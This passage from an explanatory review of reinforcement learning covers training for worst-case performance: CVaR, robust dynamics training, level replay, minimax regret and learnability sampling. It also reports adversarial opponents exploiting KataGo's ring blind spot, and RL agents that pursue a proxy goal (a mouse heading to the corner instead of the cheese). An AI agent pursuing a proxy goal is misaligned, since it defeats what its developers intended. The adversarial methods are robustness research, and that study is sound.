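Both measures improved in the first result, and many developers would accept the second. The third is a poor trade-off, because the average fell by 13% for a 1% gain on the worst tasks. The same method produced all three results, so developers have to measure the harm from targeting for each task and learning algorithm.

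*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) reports a smaller test of a related method, with mildly encouraging results. A simulated robot had to move to different goals. Its average return rose from −21.1 to −19.2, and its return on the worst half of the tasks rose from −29.2 to −28.4. The second increase is within the uncertainty, as there were only four training runs.

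### Training for the worst possible dynamics

The hard cases can also be versions of the physics. A developer may know only that a robot's mass or friction lies within some range. Worst-case training seeks the policy π with the highest return under the least favourable setting ω in that range:

maximise over π the minimum over ω of J(π, ω).

The uniform alternative is *domain randomisation*, which draws a new setting at random for each episode and maximises the average return.

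Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, change only the learning target. The agent acts in one standard environment, but each value update uses the reward plus the lowest discounted next-state value under three versions of the physics. In the two tasks where they tested a wide range of settings, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, this worst-case agent did about as well as an ordinary agent in the standard environment and better as the physics differed more from that environment. It also outperformed domain randomisation in both. A softer variant that averages over the three versions usually did better than ordinary training but did not outperform the worst-case agent.

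Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, report both worst-case and average returns on 19 tasks, with ten training runs each. Their method, M2TD3, keeps several candidates for the worst setting. It repeatedly improves the policy under the worst candidate while moving that candidate towards even harder physics. Compared with domain randomisation, the results divide almost evenly:

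- On six tasks, both the worst-case and the average return were higher.
- On seven, the worst-case return was higher and the average lower.
- On six, both were lower.

Some of these differences are small, but others are not, as the table shows.

| Task | Worst-case return, domain randomisation and M2TD3 | Average return, domain randomisation and M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole of unknown mass | 318 → 822 | 932 → 966 |
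| Four-legged robot ("Ant 2") | 1,640 → 4,130 | 6,320 → 5,440 |
| Running robot ("Small HalfCheetah 1") | 6,760 → 5,270 | 8,110 → 6,000 |

In the last row, an agent trained for the worst case did worse even in the worst case. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that worst-case training is generally less stable than training for average performance. Their softer version of M2TD3, designed to improve average performance, had a higher average than M2TD3 on only nine of the 19 tasks.

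Later work supports the view that optimisation is part of the problem. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) searched a grid for the worst physics settings and achieved about twice M2TD3's normalised worst-case score on average, although it struggled with the Ant robot. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, sample harder physics settings more often and report better results than earlier robust methods.

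Other losses occur because different conditions require conflicting behavior. For example, a robot that can't sense how slippery the floor is has to walk the same way on every floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that training across very different physics can make a policy too cautious even on the standard robot. It recommends measuring the real robot first, so that training only has to cover the remaining uncertainty.

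### What each safeguard protects against

Developers use several safeguards to limit damage elsewhere, with different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability floor | Strong regions dropping out of training | Gros and colleagues found that it stabilised EID and prevented forgetting |
| Mix of ordinary and targeted starts | Forgetting the original task | RICE did badly when every episode was a restart, and usually did best when at most half were |
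| Decaying restart rate | A permanently changed objective | Indirect: in Shi and colleagues' experiments, gains from temporary extra starts lasted after ordinary starts resumed |
| Gradual introduction of targeting | Practising hard cases before learning the basics | *EGM*'s tracking error was lower with it, and CeSoR failed in the maze without it |
| Regular updates to the targets | Practising old weaknesses | RoML did worse with a fixed set of hard tasks |

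The evidence for mixing is the most direct, because Cheng and colleagues varied the share of restarts in RICE. Setting a minimum share of ordinary samples serves much the same purpose. CeSoR and most of RoML's robot experiments draw at least a fifth of each batch from the ordinary distribution, but their main results don't isolate the effect of doing so.

For the last row, Greenberg and colleagues replaced RoML's sampler with a simple rule that selected the worst five of the first 100 tasks and then trained the agent only on those. In three of four environments, the worst-5% return fell below that of ordinary training. In one of the three, it was 1,340, compared with 1,536 for ordinary training and 1,697 for RoML. Some of the drop may come from the reduced variety of training tasks.

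The braking example shows why no single safeguard is enough. Suppose half of the episodes use ordinary starts and the other half start before the bend, which raises the bend's share of the training data to 60%. If the two situations share only some of the network's parameters, this mixture prevents training on one from overwriting what the car learned about the other, and the car learns both. But if the policy has only one braking level for both situations, the car still settles on a compromise level of 0.6, and its average on ordinary starts drops from 0.84 to 0.68.

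Reducing the restart rate to zero restores the original objective. The car with one braking level then returns to 0.2 and loses the repair, while a car with separate levels keeps it. Shi and colleagues' results resemble the second case, but their temporary starts covered all stages evenly, so the results don't show that a repair based on low scores would last as well. The ε-retrain experiments don't test a full return to ordinary starts, because the restart rate never fell below 50%.

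### When the average and the weakest regions can improve together

Suppose a weak region supplies a share s of ordinary episodes and its success rate rises by g, while the average success rate elsewhere falls by l. The overall average rises if

s · g > (1 − s) · l.

If the weak region supplies 10% of episodes and gains 45 percentage points, the other regions can lose up to five points each before the overall average falls. If it supplies only 1%, the limit is just under half a point. Fixing a rare weakness therefore barely raises the average, and slight damage elsewhere can cancel the gain.

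Performance in the weakest states and overall performance are most likely to rise together when the agent fails because it has had too little training in the weak states, can distinguish them from other states, and keeps training on the rest. The Maze map in Racetrack seems to meet these conditions. In Meerkamp's experiments, targeted starts raised success both in the map's hard regions and over the whole map. Improving the weak states can also improve performance from other starting states if episodes from those starts pass through the weak states.

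In the Guarded Maze, by contrast, the agent has to choose a path before it knows whether the guard is there. The path with the higher average return has the worse worst case, so even perfect training can't optimize both. The developer has to decide how much average return to give up for protection against the worst episodes.

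## Whether the gains reach rare and unseen environments

An agent that has learned to get out of dead ends on one Racetrack map may still fail on another. To measure this, researchers train an agent on many levels and test it on levels it has never played. The result depends heavily on whether the program that generates the training levels could also have produced the test levels.

If a generator produces a certain kind of level with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.001, 10,000 samples will contain about ten such levels, and the agent can practise on them hundreds of times. If q is 0.00001, 10,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of containing one. If q is zero, the generator cannot produce such a level, and the agent can succeed on it only if what it learned on other levels carries over.

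### Prioritized Level Replay

Much of the later work on choosing levels builds on *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), which applied prioritised replay to whole levels. The agent plays a chosen level again with its current policy, so it learns from new experience instead of stored transitions.

After an episode of T steps, PLR gives the level the score

S = (1/T) · Σₜ |Âₜ|, with Âₜ = Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ, summed from k = t to the end of the episode.

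Here δ is the prediction error, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly later errors lose weight. The score is high if the agent did much better or much worse on the level than the value network predicted.

PLR then ranks all the levels played so far, with the highest score first, and gives each level i the probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i).

P_score(i) is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). With three levels and β = 1, the probabilities are 55%, 27% and 18%. With β = 0.1, the value Jiang and colleagues used in their main experiments, the top-ranked level gets 99.9%. P_stale(i) is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. PLR includes this term because old scores become unreliable as the agent changes. With ρ = 0.1, P_stale determines a tenth of the replays. PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both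 terms.

Before each episode, PLR also decides whether to replay a level or play a new one. With a fixed set of training levels, the probability of a replay equals the share of the set the agent has already seen.

Like prioritised replay, PLR gives the agent little practice on failures that the value network correctly predicts. Jiang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent instead practises on levels at the limit of its ability and moves on to harder ones as it improves.

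Researchers tested Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) on Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games with generated levels. For each game, they trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps and tested them on unseen levels, with ten training runs per method. The table shows average test returns for six of the games.

| Game | Uniform sampling of training levels | PLR |
|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 10.9 |
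| Plunder | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Leaper | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Ninja | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| StarPilot | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.5 |

PLR raised the test return by 28% on average, and the gain was statistically significant in ten games. BigFish accounts for much of that average. Without BigFish, the average gain is about 17%, and the median game improved by about 9%. No game had a lower average return with PLR. An existing method that randomly alters the images the agent sees raised the return by 30%, and the two methods together raised it by 76%.

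On a difficult MiniGrid task, PLR with 6,000 training levels outperformed uniform sampling from the full set of about four billion, though the comparison used only three runs. More levels evidently don't help much if the agent spends most of its time on ones it learns little from.

The test levels in these experiments came from the same generators as the training levels, so the gains are on new levels of the same kind.

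### The minimax-regret guarantee

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, made two changes to PLR that give it a theoretical guarantee. The new version, robust PLR, scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels from the generator, but only so that robust PLR can score them.

The guarantee comes from treating training as a game between an agent, which chooses a policy π, and a teacher, which chooses levels. The agent's regret on level θ is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), the best achievable return minus the policy's return. The teacher chooses levels to maximise this regret, while the agent chooses its policy to maximise return. Because the policy cannot change V*, raising the return on a given level lowers the regret there.

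A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. At a Nash equilibrium of this game, the agent's policy solves

minimise over π the maximum over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)].

This is *minimax regret*, which means that no other policy has a smaller regret on its own worst level. If one policy could play every level perfectly, its worst regret would be zero, so the equilibrium policy would play every level perfectly too.

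Ordinary PLR gets a weaker guarantee because it also trains on random levels. Suppose a share p of training uses the teacher's levels, the rest uses random levels, and possible returns span a range B. At equilibrium, the policy's worst regret can exceed the minimum by up to

2B(1 − p).

If returns range from 0 to 1, this bound is 0.2 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because regret can't exceed 1. Training only on the teacher's levels removes the gap.

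The theorem describes the policy at equilibrium, and Jiang and colleagues stress that training is not guaranteed to reach it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states the same condition. The theorem also requires the teacher to have access to the true regret, and the teacher can choose only from levels that the generator can produce.

The true regret is usually unknown, so robust PLR uses one of two estimates. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the value network's average prediction over the episode. *Positive value loss* averages the terms Âₜ from PLR's score, but counts negative ones as zero. Like RARE's estimate, both can be close to zero on a level that the agent has never solved.

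In experiments, agents trained with robust PLR solved hand-designed and generated test mazes significantly more often than agents trained on random levels or with ordinary PLR, after the same number of network updates. The robust PLR agents played more levels in total, because the method does not update the network on levels played only to score them.

A car-racing experiment tested agents on tracks that the training generator could not produce. The training tracks were smooth curves defined by up to 12 control points, while the test tracks were copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too complex to describe with 12 points. Agents trained with Robust PLR drove these circuits better than agents trained on random tracks. They also outperformed agents trained with ordinary PLR, which used twice as much training data. However, random training tracks occasionally contained hairpins and other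 features of the real circuits, so many parts of the test tracks were not new.

The same experiment included PAIRED, an earlier method in which a network learns to build levels that one agent handles better than another. The network ended up building simple tracks that happened to suit one of the two agents, and the agent it was meant to train drove worse than one trained on random tracks. Choosing among random levels worked better than using PAIRED to build difficult ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that Jiang and colleagues did not repeat their tests on Procgen because PAIRED needs direct control over how a level is built.

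### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

An agent may fail on an unfamiliar level because it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, it will still navigate the maze skilfully, but to the corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and "go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*.

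When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns the same reward for pursuing either goal. Pursuing the intended goal earns more only in levels where the cheese is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls these "distinguishing levels" and studies what happens when they are rare in training but common afterwards.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 1,000 is a distinguishing level. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 of the average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may produce such a mouse. If 90% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, the same policy could lose almost 0.9. The paper's first theorem generalises this example, proving that training for the average can lead to goal misgeneralisation, but not that it will.

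The second theorem concerns minimax regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy could be optimal on every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, regret is at most ε on every level, and so is average regret over any mixture of levels, however common the distinguishing ones are. If the agent can't see everything it needs, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

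The researchers tested these predictions in three games on a 13-by-13 grid:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and distinguishing levels put it anywhere in the maze.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and distinguishing levels separate the two. The agent's input marks the dish six times and the cheese once, which encourages the agent to follow the dish.
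- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared training on random levels, robust PLR and ACCEL, which works like robust PLR but also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

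| Game | Random levels | Levels selected by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | All versions succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeded from about 1% | Most versions succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Pursued the wrong goal until about 10% | Depended on the regret estimate |

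Agents that failed on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones and often reached the corner or the dish. They therefore had the necessary skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

### How regret selection amplifies rare levels

A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret if the corner is empty and almost none if the cheese is there. Regret-based selection therefore stores and replays distinguishing levels, such as those where the cheese is elsewhere. The share of training spent on distinguishing levels was well above the share the generator produced, except in Keys and Chests with estimated regret. Once the mouse learns to follow the cheese, its regret on the distinguishing levels falls and they lose their priority.

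The amplification depends on finding distinguishing levels first. In the two cheese games, training on random levels used 200 million steps, or about 1.6 million levels if every simulator got a new level for each policy update. At a share of 0.001%, only about 16 of those levels would have been distinguishing. Robust PLR can replay the few it finds, and ACCEL can also make many altered copies of them. This may explain why ACCEL was more effective when both methods used the exact regret. In that setting, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested.

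Regret-based selection took more computation. All methods trained on the same number of steps, but robust PLR and ACCEL used additional steps to score levels, so a run in the cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of 40. To see whether extra training could close the gap, the researchers continued training with random levels in Cheese on a Dish for up to 1.5 billion steps, with three runs per setting. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually learned the right goal. At lower shares, even 7.5 times as much training didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps. The extra computation therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage in this game.

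### Remaining blind spots

Accurate regret estimates mattered most in Keys and Chests. The practical estimator compared the agent's latest average return with its best return so far on the level. In a distinguishing level, a mouse that collects too many keys rarely opens all three chests quickly by chance, so the best return on record is low and the estimated regret is too small. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. Its ability to copy levels hurt performance by filling the store with more levels that the estimator had wrongly favoured.

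Some failures also remained in the simplest game. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents trained with more advanced methods or higher shares of distinguishing levels generally collected the cheese in more positions, but several still failed at isolated positions. A high average over distinguishing levels can hide these failures, just as an average over a Racetrack map can hide a dead end.

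Another experiment selected levels by low return instead of high regret, which is like sending an agent back to the states where it scores lowest, but applied to whole levels. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training distributions, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels, probably because they almost never received a reward. Weighting by failure rate had the same problem in simulated robot navigation, whereas the Racetrack maps did not have a comparable number of impossible starts.

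### What common regret estimates measure

The theory of minimax regret is useful in practice only if the scores used to estimate regret are related to it. Rutherford and colleagues examined two of these scores, MaxMC and positive value loss, in JaxNav, a simulated task in which a robot navigates using a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels on which the success rates of a PLR-trained agent were spread evenly from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, a score that peaks when the agent succeeds half the time, and it rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability but varied so much that it also gave high priority to levels the agent had already mastered.

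They suspect the value network is the cause. The robot sees only part of its surroundings, so the network predicts returns poorly, and both estimates depend on those predictions. This may also explain why estimated regret worked better in the cheese games, where the mouse saw the whole maze and the estimator used the agent's measured return instead of a network's prediction.

The levels that each method stored during training show the consequences. The table gives averages over training from three runs per method.

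| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by PLR with positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random sample, before selection by learnability | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Selected from that sample by learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

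The levels that PLR and ACCEL stored were hardly more learnable than a random sample. In both cases the agent had already mastered the typical level, which probably explains why these methods often did no better than training on random levels.

### Learnability sampling against random levels

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures success rates directly. In the single-robot version of JaxNav, it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current agent on them and keeps the 100 with the highest learnability. The agent trains on those for 50 updates before the method draws a new sample. In MiniGrid, the method keeps 1,000 of 25,000 levels, and training is split evenly between these and random levels.

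In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, so training on random levels was a strong baseline by that measure. But over each agent's worst levels, learnability sampling had a clearly higher CVaR than training on random levels, PLR or ACCEL, across a wide range of cut-offs. The pattern was similar in MiniGrid, where most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, but learnability sampling did significantly better on the worst generated levels.

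When Rutherford and colleagues made MiniGrid levels easier by halving the maximum number of walls, learnability sampling lost its worst-case advantage and all methods performed about equally well. In JaxNav, it kept its lead even with fewer obstacles, perhaps because the robot still has to steer precisely around those that remain.

Most comparisons used roughly equal computing time. Learnability sampling runs its extra test episodes thousands at a time, so a full JaxNav run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random levels and 84 for robust PLR. For the main comparison, Rutherford and colleagues gave learnability sampling fewer updates so that its computing time matched ACCEL's. Learnability sampling still used many more simulator steps, which would matter with a slower simulator. In JaxNav with four robots, they matched updates instead of time. Learnability sampling beat random levels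 there, while PLR and ACCEL did not, but it took about 38% longer than ACCEL on the same hardware.

PLR and ACCEL improved when they scored levels by learnability, which suggests that their original scores had limited their performance. Rutherford and colleagues also tried giving equal weight to every level that the agent solved only some of the time. This did worse than learnability sampling but still outperformed the regret-based methods in JaxNav and in XLand-MiniGrid, a benchmark with millions of different tasks. So a good part of the benefit comes from leaving out levels that the agent always or never solves.

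Leaving out levels that the agent never solves could be a mistake when the agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner, and when the cheese is elsewhere, it finds it only 2% of the time, by accident. The learnability of such a level is about 0.02, so the method would rank almost any half-mastered ordinary maze above it, even though its true regret would be close to the maximum. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* notes that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation. Until someone does, the JaxNav results are good evidence about difficult levels but not about rare levels that expose a wrong goal.

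### Later results

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 revisit these questions with other tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also argues that better regret estimates are needed and proposes one, Maximised Negative Advantage, which improved performance for all the level-selection methods in its experiments. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) accepts Rutherford and colleagues' criticism and selects levels by learnability instead.

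*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) provides the most direct check on worst-case performance, varying both the level and the task the agent must complete in it. Robust PLR had a far higher CVaR than random sampling when the generator chose tasks independently of the level, but a slightly lower one when it chose tasks to fit the level. One likely reason is that independent choices often produce impossible combinations. Robust PLR mostly stored solvable ones, which helps less when the generator already avoids most impossible ones.

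*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which the agent must stay out of danger under many conditions, some of which no policy can survive. Its method, FGE, had a higher overall safety rate than random sampling, PLR, PAIRED, ACCEL and learnability sampling. FGE kept the agent safe in more of the hard conditions without losing safety in the easy ones. This suggests that learnability sampling isn't the best choice for every kind of worst case.

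### When the generator never produces the failure

None of these selection methods can increase training on a level that the generator never produces. In the cheese games, agents trained with robust PLR could not learn the right goal when every level had the cheese in the corner. The same limit applies to trained opponents if they search only situations that the generator can produce.

A developer can widen the generator's range, for instance by letting it put the cheese anywhere, but the agent then has more to learn. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) tested four increasingly broad ranges of simulated physics with three learning algorithms. Broader training raised performance in some cases and lowered it in others, and the best range depended on both the task and the algorithm.

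Editing existing levels can also produce new kinds of levels. In a variant of the cheese experiments, ACCEL could move the cheese to a random position when it edited a level. The agent then learned the intended goal even when the original generator never placed the cheese away from the corner. But the researchers had, in effect, chosen which feature to change, and an editor that could move only walls would never have separated the cheese from the corner.

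*TRACED* (2025) describes two other search methods that rely less on small random edits. CENIE prioritizes unfamiliar levels as well as high-regret ones, and ADD uses estimated regret to guide a diffusion model that generates levels. These methods can find unusual combinations of features more efficiently, but someone still has to decide which features can vary. If friction is fixed in the simulator, for example, changing the maze layout won't test how the agent behaves on ice.

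Training levels that differ only slightly from the rest are sometimes enough for an agent to generalise widely. In another test with Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing levels put the cheese only in a small area around the corner, and the researchers tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained on random levels did badly for every size of area. Regret-based selection sometimes produced agents that followed the cheese across the whole maze. These agents had learned from a few nearby exceptions that the corner itself earned no reward, so they could generalise to positions not seen in training. The Formula One results are encouraging for a similar reason, because new circuits consist largely of familiar bends.

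A new level also needs a correct reward. The cheese experiments assume that the simulator rewards the intended goal correctly in every distinguishing level. If a developer wrote the reward with only ordinary levels in mind, it may be wrong in the distinguishing ones, and more training on them would reinforce the mistake.

If no available level separates the intended goal from the proxy, the agent needs another source of information. One approach is to train it to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. The developer doesn't have to foresee the failure, but the agent must notice that something is different, and a mouse that attends only to the corner might not notice that the cheese has moved.

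## Whether retrained agents withstand opponents that search for new failures

Unlike a fixed set of test levels, an opponent can adapt to changes in the agent. The strictest test of retraining is to freeze the retrained agent and train a new opponent against it.

Let W(ν, π) be the share of games that opponent ν wins against agent π. Retraining π against an old opponent ν_old produces a new agent π′ that loses to ν_old less often. Training a new opponent against π′ means searching for the maximum of W(ν, π′) over all possible opponents, which is at least W(ν_old, π′) and may be much higher. For example, if an agent has 1,000 weaknesses and retraining repairs 990 of them, an opponent that can steer the game towards one of the other ten may still win nearly every time. An opponent that wins proves that π′ has a weakness, but a losing opponent doesn't prove that π′ has none, because the search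 may have been poor.

Uesato and colleagues' opponent for simulated humanoids chose only the starting conditions. In a board game, the opponent acts on every turn, and the most thorough experiments with such opponents use Go.

### The rings that KataGo misjudges

KataGo, created by David Wu, learns Go mainly through self-play, as AlphaZero does. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move for a late-2023 version. An agent's strength in ordinary play is little evidence of whether it has hidden weaknesses, so Regret-Guided Search Control's higher win rate against KataGo doesn't show whether it can withstand opponents that search for new failures.

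Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. In a *cyclic attack*, the opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. It could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside, a defence that amateurs find easily.

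*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced this attack. The researchers trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its internal parameters. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers report that the opponent won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% when KataGo used ten million. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers also learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several superhuman programs with it.

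In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that KataGo's network counts liberties with a simple local method that works in over 99.9% of cases. Such a method can fail when a group forms a ring. Rings seldom occur when KataGo plays itself, so self-play does little to train the network to use a better method.

### Starting practice games from known rings

In December 2022, Wu applied targeted retraining to KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other variants of the attack.

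Retraining worked against the original opponent, which no longer won any games against the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents. The table includes their results and some from the original project. The last column compares the total compute used to train each opponent with that used to train the network it attacked.

| KataGo network | Opponent | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate | Relative training cost |
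|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic opponent | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | The same opponent | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | The same opponent | 4,096 | 3% | 11% |
| May 2024 | Another new opponent, which creates bigger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
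| May 2024 | The same bigger-ring opponent | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic opponent's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. But a new opponent then won 75% of its games, and its win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it. It also beat older KataGo networks, so the latest round of retraining probably hadn't created the weakness.

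More search helped KataGo, but at a price. Sixteen times as many visits reduced the last opponent's win rate only from 75% to 56%.

Another opponent found a weakness unrelated to rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original opponent that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. In its "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the opponent's dead groups comes back to life. This opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it largely lost when KataGo searched more. After Wu added such positions to KataGo's training, the opponent won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

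### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's restarts depended on people to write down suitable positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried an automated arms race, beginning with the June 2022 network and the original opponent. They repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest opponent and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the opponent further until it wins again or uses up its computing budget.

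KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each opponent when it used 256 visits. It also kept beating opponents from earlier rounds, partly because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely won every game, even though the opponents played poorly apart from their one trick.

No defence round followed the ninth attack, so the final opponent played against the finished network. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like minimax-regret training, this method guarantees robustness only if it reaches an equilibrium. At an equilibrium in Go, no opponent could win more than half its games on average when playing each colour equally often, so the 59% win rate shows that nine rounds weren't enough to reach one.

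Tseng and colleagues trained two more opponents that never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, which is well above the superhuman threshold, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The defence therefore worked much better against new opponents when KataGo searched more.

Every opponent in the nine rounds and both new opponents used rings. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn to defend against them largely one at a time.

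The arms race also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The original June 2022 network beat the final network in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness. They had also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features, so practice against attackers may not explain the whole decline.

### Changing the network

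If the problem arises because the network processes the board locally, another design might avoid it. KataGo's networks were then *convolutional*, meaning that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a *transformer* can compare distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch, and it played at the level of top humans when it used 32,768 visits. The original opponent, without further training, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the opponent won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

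Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face strategies that expose its mistakes. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In 24 games from the original cyclic opponent, this network had what they call an attack probability of 24%, compared with 70% for a convolutional network trained on the same human games. They did not train a new opponent against the mixed network, so the result is comparable to KataGo's success against old attacks, a kind of success that did not last in the experiments by Tseng and colleagues.

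Wu still considered the problem unsolved in an interview published in March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He said KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but too many special cases remain. The outcome of a race to capture can depend on the number of liberties, the sizes of enclosed spaces, and how many groups are involved. Five such features with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and an attacker needs only one that KataGo hasn't learned.

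KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to transformers in August. Its strongest network is now a transformer. The project's training updates mention no tests against newly trained opponents. The new networks are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so they may not share its weakness, but the earlier result is a good reason to test them.

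### Opponents that push robots

In simulated robotics, the opponent usually applies forces to the robot. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) used the same worst-case objective as training for uncertain physics, but replaced the physics setting with a second trained policy, the adversary. The adversary might push a running robot's feet, for example, and its reward was the negative of the agent's. The method trained the two policies in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned.

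Pinto's team compares this with practising on hard examples, because the adversary learns to produce situations where the agent does badly. The limit on the adversary's force works like the fraction α in CVaR. A stronger adversary focuses training on worse outcomes, but if it is too strong, the agent can't learn.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per method on each of five tasks. In four of them, agents trained with an adversary had higher average returns than ordinary TRPO agents, even with no disturbance during the test. The two methods did about equally well on the fifth, the easy task of balancing a pendulum. The agents trained with an adversary also coped better with changes in mass and friction. In Go, by contrast, practice against an adversary came with a loss of playing strength.

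An agent can still learn to handle one adversary's behavior and little else. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary produces wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops.

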